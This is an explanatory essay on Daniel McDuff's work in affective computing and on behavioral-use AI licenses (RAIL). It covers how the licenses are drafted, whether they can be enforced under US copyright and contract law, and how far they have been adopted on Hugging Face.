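# Daniel McDuff on behavioral-use licensing and responsible AI development

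## Daniel McDuff's career and the origin of Responsible AI Licenses

Daniel McDuff is a research scientist at Google who builds systems that measure human emotion and physiology. He is also one of the researchers behind Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a volunteer initiative that drafts licenses of the same name for AI software and models. These licenses let developers share their work with the public while forbidding particular uses, such as surveillance or disinformation.

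Responsible AI Licenses address developers' loss of control over work they release. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, point out that the same neural network design can be trained on different pictures to find cancerous regions in a mammogram, recognize faces, or pick out people and buildings from an unmanned vehicle. Whoever publishes the design has little control over which of these it is used for. A developer who feared misuse usually had to either release the work without limits or hold it back. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full model, training code and dataset, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Withholding work also prevents other researchers from checking it or building on it. RAIL describes the developer's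 position as a "moral dilemma".

### What a license does

Contractor and colleagues define a license as a contract in which the owner of intellectual property (the licensor) gives a person or organization (the licensee) permission to use it. This permission can come with conditions, as it often does in ordinary software licenses. Some allow use only inside the licensee's own company, some forbid changes to the code, and some apply only in certain countries. A behavioral-use clause is another such condition, one that permits or forbids particular uses.

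An artifact is the thing being licensed. In AI, it may be a dataset, source code, a trained model or a finished application, and a developer can license each under different terms. A derivative is a work made from a licensed artifact. A common example is a model that a second developer has fine-tuned, or trained further on new data.

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition, does not accept licenses that restrict use, so a RAIL falls outside that definition however freely it allows copying. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are open-source licenses that require little more than that copies keep the copyright notice. "Open weights" means that the developer has put a model's trained parameters up for download, with or without the code and data.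 The term does not specify what the downloader may do with them.

### From Cambridge to Google

McDuff took his first degrees at Cambridge, where he concentrated on machine learning, and completed his PhD at the MIT Media Lab in 2014. In a March 2018 podcast from Microsoft Research (2018), he said he had wanted to apply machine learning to social problems and not only to tasks like predicting stock prices. His doctoral adviser, Rosalind Picard, was then working on tools for people on the autism spectrum who find other people's emotions hard to read. Her 1997 book *Affective Computing* founded the field of that name, which McDuff describes as the design of systems that can "read, interpret and respond to human emotion".

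He later became director of research at Affectiva, a company that grew out of the Media Lab. There he built software that recognizes facial expressions and led the analysis of a database of facial expression videos, described in a University of Washington talk notice as the world's largest. Some of this research had obvious commercial and political uses. The publications listed on his MIT Media Lab page include one on predicting from viewers' faces whether they liked an advertisement and meant to buy the product, and another on using voters' reactions to election debates to measure which candidate they preferred.

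McDuff still held the Affectiva post in April 2016, according to a RedZone Tech biography (2016), and had joined Microsoft by January 2017. He led Microsoft's research on affective technology and had become a principal researcher by February 2022, when he spoke at Carnegie Mellon University's *VASC Seminar*. He has since moved to Google. The Org's *Daniel McDuff*, an entry in a third-party staff directory, lists him as a staff research scientist there. An online bibliography, also titled *Daniel McDuff*, gives Google as his current affiliation and lists at least 213 papers from 2010 to 2025, many of the recent ones on language models and wearable sensors in health.

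### Measuring a pulse with a camera

One of McDuff's earliest systems, which measures a person's pulse from video, best shows what is at stake in this work. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The change is too small to see, but an ordinary webcam records it. Software finds the face in the video, separates skin from background and tracks the skin's color from frame to frame. The color rises and falls with the pulse, so a signal that repeats 1.2 times a second means 72 beats a minute. The software can also use the video to measure breathing rate and heart rate variability, the small differences in timing between beats, which correlate with stress.

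As a graduate student, McDuff helped build a mirror with a camera behind two-way glass that displayed the heart rate of whoever looked into it. At Microsoft, he and his colleagues put the method on an augmented-reality headset. Their system, CardioLens, shows the wearer another person's pulse superimposed on that person's body. McDuff told the Microsoft podcast that the method was usually accurate to within one or two beats a minute on regular video. Movement, changing light and talking made the task harder, and he said his group was still working on those conditions. CardioLens was an early research project with no real-world users.

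He had specific medical uses in mind. A surgeon attaching a transplanted organ could check whether blood was reaching it, a hospital could monitor intensive care patients without wiring them to sensors, and a rescue team could scan a scene for survivors. The method also works in the dark with infrared cameras.

The features that help the surgeon would also help someone taking the measurement in secret. The camera works without contact, the hardware is cheap and widespread, and two-way glass can hide it. A border guard, an employer or an insurer could in principle use the same software to look for signs of stress or illness in people without their consent. McDuff evidently took this possibility seriously, since his 2018 publications include a paper on camouflage against video-based physiological measurement.

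In the podcast he raised several of these worries himself. He asked where the data would go, how people would know that a sensor was on, and what would happen to a guest in a home where a device is always watching. He also worried that people would overestimate a machine that appears emotional and trust it with tasks it does badly. He mostly proposed remedies in design, saying that people should choose to switch sensors on and always be able to switch them off. Asked about regulation, he said that social norms and government rules both had a purpose, but that he preferred to concentrate on norms because an engineer can influence them every day at work.

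However, an opt-in rule protects people only from designers who adopt it, and anyone who downloads the published method can leave the rule out. McDuff's own work has this problem, because in 2019 he published iPhys, an open toolbox for measuring physiology from video.

### Guidelines for emotion recognition

While McDuff was at Microsoft, he and eight co-authors, including Picard, turned these concerns into detailed advice. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy et al., 2021) begins with a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams. An algorithm shown only her face would report anger, but one shown the full picture, which includes a fist pump, would more likely report excitement. Neither could determine what she felt without asking her, and even her own answer might be unreliable.

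Companies were nonetheless selling such systems for screening job candidates, watching students during remote exams, detecting lies and supporting people with depression. Hernandez and colleagues describe three kinds of possible harm: denying someone a job, a loan or another important service; physical or psychological injury; and infringement of human rights, chiefly privacy. People underrepresented in the training data, including minorities and neurodivergent people, face a greater risk of unequal treatment.

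Their 12 guidelines fall into four categories. Under *communication*, developers should not present a prediction as the truth about someone's feelings, and should explain the system's purpose and limits in specific language that users understand. Under *consent*, developers must get permission from both users and bystanders before measuring them. People should be able to describe in their own words what they are agreeing to, and to refuse without losing access to important opportunities. The authors note that many people may not know a camera can measure their heart rate, so general consent to being filmed would not be enough. *Calibration* means training on data that represent the people the system will measure, allowing for individual and cultural differences, and letting users correct the results. *Contingency* means preparing for things to go wrong. Users should be able to delete their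 data and complain anonymously to someone accountable, and the system should detect conditions unlike those it was trained for.

Some of the practical advice is simple and good. A car's safety system can report "closed eyes", which a camera can observe, instead of "drowsiness". A stress-management app can tell users that their physiology has changed and let them decide what it means. Emotional data should stay private by default, and an expert with time to question the prediction should make important decisions and be accountable for them.

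Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 guidelines have limits. The guideline on free choice may be impossible to meet in hiring, because a job applicant cannot freely refuse an employer's software. The experts who understand the technology also usually have no direct control over how others use it, because companies sell emotion recognition as a general service that other companies use to build their own products. Even if a developer follows all the guidelines, its customers may not follow any of them.

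### How RAIL began

When those guidelines appeared, McDuff was already arguing for a tool that developers could enforce in court. RAIL came out of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. The founders met there, according to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*. The article quotes Danish Contractor of IBM Research, Julia Haines of Google, academy co-chair Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, and Christopher Hines, the patent lawyer who wrote the first licenses. It does not mention McDuff, but he belonged to the academy and told the Microsoft podcast in 2018 that its task group was studying the ethics of AI. The 2020 preprint, which became a conference paper in 2022, lists him as a member of RAIL.

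McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues date the proposal for behavioral-use licenses to 2018 in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, while RAIL says the initiative was established in 2019. These dates can both be right, because the founders spent most of a year in discussion with Hines before they published anything, and RAIL's *Responsible AI Source Code License* is dated February 12, 2019. The founders probably developed the idea and began drafting in 2018, then launched the initiative publicly in 2019.

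The earlier date also fits one of the events that prompted the project. In a webinar with McDuff and Contractor, summarized in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the speakers traced RAIL to concern about technology released without enough ethical thought, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and the scandal broke in March 2018. The founders gave VentureBeat more everyday examples. An insurer might use a fitness app to raise customers' premiums, or someone might adapt a camera filter to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people.

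Contractor complained that nobody could enforce ethical guidelines. Legislation can be enforced, but he and his co-authors thought it was too slow to keep up with new software. A license falls between the two. It suits the preference McDuff had expressed in the podcast because an engineer can attach one on the day of release, without waiting for a legislature, and so make a norm known to everyone who downloads the work. A license also gives the licensor grounds to sue, which a norm alone does not.

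RAIL launched with two sample licenses. The end-user license governs what customers do with a software package. The source code license lets other developers copy, change and redistribute code if they pass on the restrictions. Both licenses list forbidden uses and allow everything else. According to RAIL's *FAQ*, the first version covered four areas, namely healthcare, justice, media and surveillance. The initiative drew up the list itself, called it a starting point, and conceded that no universal definition of "responsible" exists.

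The restrictions cover McDuff's own field. RAIL's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022), a revision of the first one, forbids using the code to predict criminal behavior from heart rate, perspiration, breathing or the analysis of faces and emotions. It also bans using the code to set insurance premiums or to make realistic synthetic video of people without a label. The license shows how hard it is to separate medical use from surveillance in a contract. The healthcare terms forbid diagnosis "without human oversight", which implies that a supervised diagnosis is acceptable, but the surveillance terms forbid inferring anyone's medical conditions except to make software or hardware more accessible. Read literally, the surveillance terms would stop a hospital from using the code to detect an irregular heartbeat with a camera, even with a doctor in the room. A court might decide that the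 word "surveillance" in the heading narrows the ban, but a hospital could not be sure of that in advance. Hines, who wrote the original terms, told VentureBeat at the launch that he expected several legal challenges.

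## How a behavioral-use license works and whether it can be enforced

A behavioral-use license usually rests on copyright, which lets the author of a program stop other people from copying, changing or sharing it. Anyone who breaks the license's terms can lose the permission it gives. Contractor and colleagues argue that developers can use this familiar mechanism to make responsible use "legally enforceable", and they end their paper with a sample license.

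### The sample license

The sample license is based on Apache 2.0. Under its opening terms, anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the license. Each contributor then grants the licensee a free, worldwide right to copy the work, build on it and distribute it. The main difference from Apache is a list of restrictions. The licensee agrees not to use the software or any derivative for three purposes: distributing "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", imitating human characteristics so that people mistake the AI for a person, and altering someone's likeness or voice to damage their reputation. The sample includes a placeholder where the licensor can add more restrictions.

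Anyone who distributes any part of the work must include a full copy of the license. Suppose a developer publishes a voice model, a startup fine-tunes it, and a customer downloads the startup's version. The customer also receives the original terms, which prohibit using the model to ruin a rival's reputation with a faked recording. The GNU General Public License (GPL) uses the same technique to keep modified versions of free software free. Under RAIL's definition of a RAIL license, downstream terms must contain "at minimum" the same restrictions, so a later developer can add restrictions but not remove any.

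If a licensee breaks a use restriction, the licensor may end the license and demand that the licensee return or destroy every copy. The licensor may also notify the people affected and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. (The sample names the licensor as the violator in that notice, evidently a mistake for the licensee.) Another term lets the licensor disable the software with built-in instructions, but someone with the source code could delete them.

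The licensor can also sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. A contract claim requires an agreement that the licensee broke. An infringement claim requires no agreement, but the licensor must have a valid copyright in a work that someone copied or changed without permission. Much of the later dispute about enforcement is over whether an AI developer can establish either an agreement or a valid copyright.

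### Where the clauses come from

Contractor and colleagues based some of their example clauses on the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, turning several of its ethical principles into promises by the licensee. One principle is that people should know when an AI system made a decision affecting them, and the matching clause requires the licensee to tell them. Some clauses are narrower than the principles they came from. Another principle opposes imitating a person's appearance or voice to damage a reputation or manipulate other people, but the matching clause mentions only reputation. A scammer who cloned someone's voice to get money from that person's parents would be manipulating them, but might not damage anyone's reputation.

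Other clauses are very broad. Contractor and colleagues recognize the danger of broad wording and cite the license for the data format JSON, which says the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". They note that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil. "Untrustworthy information" is more specific than "Evil", but a judge would still have to decide which information is untrustworthy.

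They based the remaining examples on the documentation of particular models. IBM's AI FactSheets record how a developer trained and tested a model and where it performs badly, and a licensor can turn each weakness into a restriction. One FactSheet describes an object detector that does poorly with dim or low-resolution pictures. Security footage is often both, so the example clause forbids using the detector in law enforcement, security or surveillance. Another describes an image captioner that always produces a caption, even for objects absent from its training data. A wrong caption could endanger a blind person, so the clause forbids using the captioner to identify things for people with visual impairments. These clauses are easier to apply because a court can establish what a product is for more easily than whether its output is propaganda. But they also take decisions away from other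 people, such as a blind user who knows the captions are unreliable and might still prefer them to nothing.

The simplest example is a weather forecasting model that its developers trained on data from the northeastern United States. According to its FactSheet, its predictions for other places are very poor. A wrong storm warning can lead to deaths, so Contractor and colleagues propose a clause that forbids the licensee to provide forecasts for places outside that region.

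They do not consider how this clause would apply to a derivative, where it would work badly. Suppose a meteorologist in Kenya retrains the model on 20 years of Kenyan data and shows that the new version forecasts Kenyan weather well. The sample license applies its restrictions to any derivative, and the meteorologist must pass them on unchanged. People may therefore use the new model only to forecast weather in the northeastern United States, where it is now probably worse than the original. They may not use it in Kenya, even though the reason for the ban no longer applies there.

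A ban on propaganda does not have this problem, because retraining a model does not make propaganda harmless. A licensor who bases clauses on test results could avoid the problem by allowing forecasts in any region where the licensee has tested the model and published the results. Otherwise, each licensee would have to find the original licensor and ask for an exemption.

### Limits that the paper concedes

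Contractor and colleagues offer their clauses as illustrations and admit several obstacles to using them. Developers may not want such licenses, since studies cited by Contractor and colleagues found that permissive licenses attract more contributors. Licensors must also detect violations, and unlicensed use of a spelling corrector is harder to notice than unlicensed use of an online photo, which is fairly easy to spot. Compliance with a behavioral-use clause is harder still to monitor, because the licensor must learn both who has the software and what they are doing with it. Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or regular reports, which would suit a company with a few paying customers better than a developer whose model has been downloaded by thousands of strangers.

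Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so an independent developer who shares code on GitHub may not be able to afford to sue a large corporation that breaks the license terms. Contractor and colleagues propose publishing lists of violations and having lawyers pursue repeat offenders for free. They also warn that unenforced licenses could add to "ethics washing", the shallow show of ethical conduct that critics see in voluntary guidelines.

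Developers cannot add behavioral-use clauses to software that builds on code under version 3 of the GPL, because that license forbids adding restrictions when the code is passed on. Apache 2.0 does allow new terms on derivatives. Licenses can also conflict when a developer releases a model on looser terms than those of its training data. If every developer writes different clauses, licensees will need lawyers to compare them. Contractor and colleagues suggested shared collections of clauses and a license generator, an idea that McDuff and others later developed.

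Licensing also favors whoever owns the technology. Someone who objects to the terms has to go without the software, and Contractor and colleagues concede that their licenses give people no direct way to say "no" and keep the benefits.

McDuff and his co-authors' best reply on enforcement is that the license would deter many violations. Company lawyers already review the licenses of outside software, and a firm that fears a lawsuit will follow the terms without being sued. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital chain, but it would not deter an anonymous person making fake pornography at home, and it works on companies only as long as their lawyers think the licensor could win.

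They also point out that some developers can cut a customer off if they offer their model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Henderson and Lemley (2025) give an example in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and OpenAI banned the chatbot developer's account without needing a court. However, a developer can only do this if it monitors its customers and keeps the model's weights private. RAIL's founders wanted to help people who release their work, and those people can't cut off access once someone has downloaded it.

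### Whether anyone owns the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most of these terms would be hard to enforce in court, mainly because developers probably own no copyright in their models' weights. The lawyer Kate Downing, whom they cite, had already argued in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023) that the clauses in behavioral-use licenses are vague and that copyright in weights is doubtful.

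US copyright protects only works with a human author. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist" because the machine determines how to carry it out, and the office has refused to register several AI-generated images on that basis. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

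Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect. Both are long strings of numbers, but a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also see little hope in a claim based on the training data, because developers mostly take that data from the web and do not own it. Developers would also be reluctant to tell a court that a model contains its training data, because the authors now suing them make the same argument. The software that runs a model may well qualify for copyright, but users can replace it with other software.

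Even a valid copyright might not be enough to enforce a behavioral restriction. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, from covenants, which are separate promises. A licensor can sue for infringement only over a condition, and one federal appeals court also requires a link between the condition and the rights that copyright protects. A limit on copying clearly has that link, but a ban on spreading propaganda may not, because it concerns what people do with a model after they have copied it.

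The ownership argument is much weaker against code than against models. People write source code, so copyright protects it, and RAIL's first licenses covered source code and finished software. McDuff's iPhys toolbox would be safer to license than a set of weights. The argument is about US law, though Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar problems in Canada and the European Union.

### Enforcing the terms as a contract

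Without copyright, the licensor must rely on contract, and so needs an agreement with the person who misused the model. US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept. In a 2025 case, a federal appeals court contrasted these with terms merely posted on a website, which it considered unenforceable. Meta and Stability AI now make people click before downloading weights from their official pages. The 2022 sample license only provides that using the software counts as accepting the terms, so a licensor who adopted it would be wise to require a click too.

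Clicking to accept a license binds only the person who clicks. People regularly re-upload open models with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to the original terms. This is a serious problem for RAIL, which depends on each developer passing the restrictions on. A licensor that holds a copyright could sue the downloader for infringement, but one with only a contract would have to find and sue whoever removed the terms.

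A contract claim can fail even against someone who clicked to accept the license. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state contract claims that amount to copyright claims. The website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its content, but a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control the copying of material it did not own. Several other appeals courts are much less willing to find preemption, so the result may depend on where the licensor sues.

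Henderson and Lemley expect this doctrine to weaken terms that forbid training a competing model the most, and they think behavioral-use clauses have better prospects. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety, neither of which copyright law covers. A narrow clause against a recognized harm, which the licensee clicked to accept, therefore has a reasonable chance in court, and a much better one than a broad clause against "untrustworthy information" attached to a file that has been redistributed several times.

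### No test case so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce behavioral-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. The license of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator with open weights, forbids using it to harass people. People have nonetheless modified open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that did this, but no developer has sued over such pictures. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. The cost of suing cannot fully explain why developers haven't sued, since some of them are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suspect the bigger reason is that the developers' legal case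 is weak.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a behavioral-use clause in a model license. The closest lawsuit, which concerns data rather than a model, was filed in November 2025 by the legal research company Fastcase, alleging that Alexi had used a licensed database to train and run a commercial AI product (Proskauer, *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, 2025). The case may show how courts read terms such as "internal research", but it will not settle who owns a model's weights.

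California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to put hidden labels in the content their systems produce. In the version that Henderson and Lemley describe, a developer that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the labeling intact. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours.

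California amended the act on September 30, 2026, only weeks after it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment, SB 1000, took effect immediately. It extended the act to small developers by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. It also rewrote the licensees' obligations, so the 96-hour rule may no longer apply in its original form.

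The act gives RAIL limited support. It shows that a legislature considers license terms useful, but the duty protects a label and does not forbid harmful uses. The original version also ordered licensees directly to stop using a system after revocation, and that order does not depend on anyone owning the weights. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave this to developers' private terms. Legislation would solve the ownership problem but bring back the delay that RAIL's founders wanted to avoid.

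### The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet

McDuff has since co-authored a paper that assesses these licenses more cautiously, *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024). It collects more than 250 resources for people who build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. The resources cover text, vision and speech, and include tools for finding and cleaning data, estimating a model's environmental impact, testing it and releasing it. Longpre and colleagues chose entries mainly for their popularity, usefulness and documentation, but also included some good but little-known tools. The cheatsheet is for small and medium-sized teams, including academic researchers and startups. Longpre and colleagues expect large developers such as Google and OpenAI to follow stricter practices.

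Such teams rarely have the money to sue, so they need realistic advice about licenses. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often release a model with no license or choose one without being well informed. They advise developers to consider the data, the uses they can and cannot foresee, and the law. They also recommend planning how to restrict access and let people report misuse, but warn that developers sometimes exaggerate the benefits of monitoring.

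McDuff was one of five curators of the Cheatsheet's material on choosing a license, which advises developers to see licenses that restrict use more as a way of setting norms than as binding contracts. This is clearly more cautious than the 2022 paper, which called for "legally enforceable" conditions, although that paper also recommended licenses for "creating, expanding, and enforcing responsible behavioral norms". The Cheatsheet has 23 authors, including Peter Henderson, so the difference does not establish that McDuff himself had changed his mind.

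## How the licenses spread, and the case for standard clauses and tracking

If a behavioral-use license works mostly by setting norms, its success depends on how many developers adopt it and whether users know what it forbids. The number of models with a RAIL on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, rose from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024. Since then, the share of licensed models that use a RAIL has roughly halved, and some prominent developers have dropped their use restrictions.

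### From BLOOM to Stable Diffusion

In August 2022 RAIL published a naming scheme in which letters show what the use restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. A RAIL-MS restricts the use of a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets licensees change the artifact and pass it on under terms of their choice, as long as those terms include the behavioral-use clauses. A license that allows only research use can be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL. RAIL offers both kinds to authors of scientific papers.

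The letters are useful because developers often want to restrict one part of a system but not another. BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience research collaboration, is an early example. Its license restricts the weights and anything derived from them, including fine-tuned versions and models trained to imitate BLOOM, but leaves the code under ordinary open-source terms. The RAIL initiative helped write this license.

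Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out in the same month as the naming scheme and probably did more than any other model to spread the licenses. Anyone who fine-tuned it to draw in a particular style and published the result had to pass on the clauses, so each published version added another RAIL model. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, followed in 2023 with an OpenRAIL license adapted to code, which includes a ban on generating malware.

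The count of 41,700 models is hard to interpret because derivatives inherit the license. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion uses a RAIL because the license requires it, and may never have read the clauses. The count therefore partly reflects how popular Stable Diffusion was, rather than how many developers chose use restrictions.

### Llama, Gemma and the question of influence

Meta and Google wrote their own terms for the Llama and Gemma models. These contain behavioral-use clauses but are not RAIL texts, and they can include commercial conditions that an OpenRAIL would not allow. Llama 2's license, for example, requires a separate agreement for products with more than 700 million monthly users.

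In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of several such licenses by counting the two-word sequences they share. Most overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other license, and some were almost identical. The BLOOM, Llama and Gemma terms all restrict harassment, but in different words.

This is weak evidence that RAIL influenced Meta or Google. Online services banned harassment in their terms of use long before 2019, and company lawyers could have started from those terms. Any two English contracts will also share some two-word sequences. RAIL may have helped make it normal to attach such rules to downloadable weights, and the timing fits, but the overlap in wording can't establish that. There is clearer evidence of official interest in France, where PEReN, the government's center of expertise on digital regulation,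 says it prefers open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage".

### What the 2024 study found

The figures up to January 2024 come from McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. They presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*. It is a position paper that uses data to argue for a policy.

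The authors found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face with a license. Apache was the most common at 38.1%, then RAIL at 24.0%, MIT at 17.5% and Creative Commons at 7.5%. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind the other three. Downloads are probably the better guide to how many people the clauses reach, because Hugging Face has many models that hardly anyone uses.

They also interviewed four researchers and developers who had released well-known projects under such licenses. All four said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. A roboticist wanted terms against harming people or property, which existing licenses did not include. Another interviewee said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources to adapt a license. These interviews help explain why people adopt a RAIL, but the authors did not interview developers who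 had considered one and chosen MIT or Apache instead, and who could have explained what puts people off.

For the third part of the study, the authors collected 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those of BLOOM, StarCoder, Llama 2 and GRID, a robotics platform. Two authors independently labeled what each clause restricted, and they then grouped the clauses into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Only some covered healthcare or the military. Nearly every clause simply prohibited a use, though a few had exceptions. One bans medical advice from an unaccredited system unless a medical professional oversees it or the use is internal research with independent oversight.

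### Standardized customization

These findings led McDuff and colleagues to propose "standardized customization". Developers would choose restrictions from a shared catalog instead of writing their own. Each restriction would have the same wording in every license, but a medical team and a robotics team could still choose different ones.

The main argument for standard clauses is that modern AI systems combine parts from many sources. A company that builds a home-care robot from a navigation model whose license bans weapons and a language model whose license bans unsupervised medical advice will probably have to obey both sets of restrictions. An engineer can combine the two lists in minutes if both licenses use standard clauses, but if each developer wrote its own, the company needs a lawyer to work out whether "harm", "injury" and "risk of bodily harm" mean the same thing. Standard wording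 would also make it much easier to build the software McDuff and colleagues proposed, which would scan a project's components and list the clauses that apply.

RAIL launched a license generator based on this model in March 2024. The user first chooses an OpenRAIL, a research-only license or a plain RAIL. RAIL describes the plain RAIL as including behavioral-use clauses and possibly further limits on who may use the artifact and how. The user then selects the artifacts to license, and the generator adds ten mandatory clauses and offers 15 optional ones. Each finished license has its own identifier and lists the template version used, so a licensee can check that nobody has altered the text.

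McDuff told VentureBeat when the tool launched that many AI developers are uncomfortable writing legal terms because they are not lawyers, and worry that terms they wrote themselves would have gaps. He said the tool was a way to put ethical principles into "something that does have legal teeth". He thought "everyone across the board" would adopt some clauses, such as those on discrimination and disinformation.

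Standard wording helps with the confusion the interviewees described, but the catalog consists of general harms, and a fixed list has no room for precise clauses based on one model's test results, like the weather model's regional limit. A good catalog could include a fill-in clause that limits a model to the conditions its developer has tested. With mandatory clauses, some contested questions are also already decided for the developer, and McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that standardization involves value judgments about which behaviors are riskier.

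In the 14 months to May 2025, people used the generator to create 308 licenses, not counting those with no name or with "test" in the name. Research-only licenses were the most popular. More than half of the licenses covered models. Nearly half covered source code, which surprised the authors because earlier behavioral-use licenses had mostly covered models. About half of the users customized their clauses. The projects included software for autonomous driving, medical analysis and computer vision at sea, as well as an atmospheric model that McDuff co-wrote.

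McDuff and colleagues see these licenses as evidence of demand, since they did little to advertise the tool. But the demand is fairly small. Hugging Face gained tens of thousands of RAIL models over roughly the same period, so nearly all of them must have got their terms elsewhere, unless a few generated licenses each covered many models.

### Whether adoption is still growing

For the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues also repeated the survey of Hugging Face, which by then had about 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of them licensed. They report that 12.1% of "models" were under a RAIL and 61.5% under an open-source license. They must mean licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million, more than the number with any license. On that basis, about 79,000 models had a RAIL.

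| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models under a RAIL nearly doubled after January 2024, consistent with the "increasing adoption" reported in the paper's abstract. But the total number of licensed models almost quadrupled, so the RAIL share fell by half. Hugging Face gained a net 476,000 or so licensed models, of which about 37,000, or 8%, were under a RAIL. Developers choosing a license in this period were much less likely to choose a RAIL than those in 2023.

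The two surveys may not have grouped licenses in the same way. The 2024 paper counted 3,566 Llama 2 repositories separately from RAIL, while the 2025 paper says it does not distinguish between RAILs and other licenses with behavioral-use clauses. If its 12.1% includes Llama and Gemma, the fall was slightly steeper, because the 2024 figure rises to 26% with Llama 2 added. If the 12.1% leaves them out, they belong to the remaining 26.4% of licensed models, which are neither RAIL nor open source. The share of models with use restrictions might then have fallen less, or even risen. But these numbers do not support the claim that RAILs are gaining ground on open-source licenses.

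### Why compliance is hard to track

McDuff and colleagues want the next tools to track who adopts the licenses and whether licensees obey them. Adoption is already fairly easy to track, because Hugging Face lists each model's license in a form that software can read and GitHub lets people search a vast amount of code. Standard clauses would make such searches more reliable. So might IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licensing from the engineering association IEEE. RAIL was working on it with IEEE in 2022, and the 2025 paper describes it as recently published.

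Checking whether licensees obey the clauses is much harder. Companies that enforce open-source licenses use scanners, which compare the files in a project with known code and license texts. A scanner can detect that a program loads Stable Diffusion, and so that a RAIL applies. But it can't detect whether someone is using the model to illustrate a children's book or to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, because the same few lines of code load the model in both cases. The prompts and pictures would show the difference, but they are usually on a private computer and never appear in the code.

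McDuff and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. The simplest is a public forum where people can report violations, modeled on an existing question-and-answer site about open source. A developer could also fingerprint a model, for example by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious service gives that answer, it is probably running the developer's model, but the fingerprint doesn't show what the service's customers do with it. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, connect a harmful picture or text to the model that made it, but they don't identify the person responsible.

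Developers could also train a model to fail at forbidden tasks. That would make detection less important, but people who have the weights may be able to undo the change by retraining the model. A tool that could detect how people use a downloaded model would have to monitor their computers. Many users would reasonably refuse this, and it would be hard to reconcile with McDuff's view that people should choose whether a sensor is on.

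For now, the reporting forum looks like the most useful of these ideas for small developers because it is cheap and victims have a reason to use it. It would catch public harms, such as deepfakes, far better than private ones, such as an employer secretly screening job applicants.

### An audit of simpler licenses

Compliance with permissive licenses such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD is much easier to check, because anyone can look in the files for the license text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers include both. They linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub that use them, then checked each one for the text and notice.

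Of 4,077 models on Hugging Face with a permissive license label, 95.8% lacked the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The authors think the design of the two websites explains much of this gap. GitHub users usually put a license file in the project's main folder, while Hugging Face users usually select a label for the model's description page.

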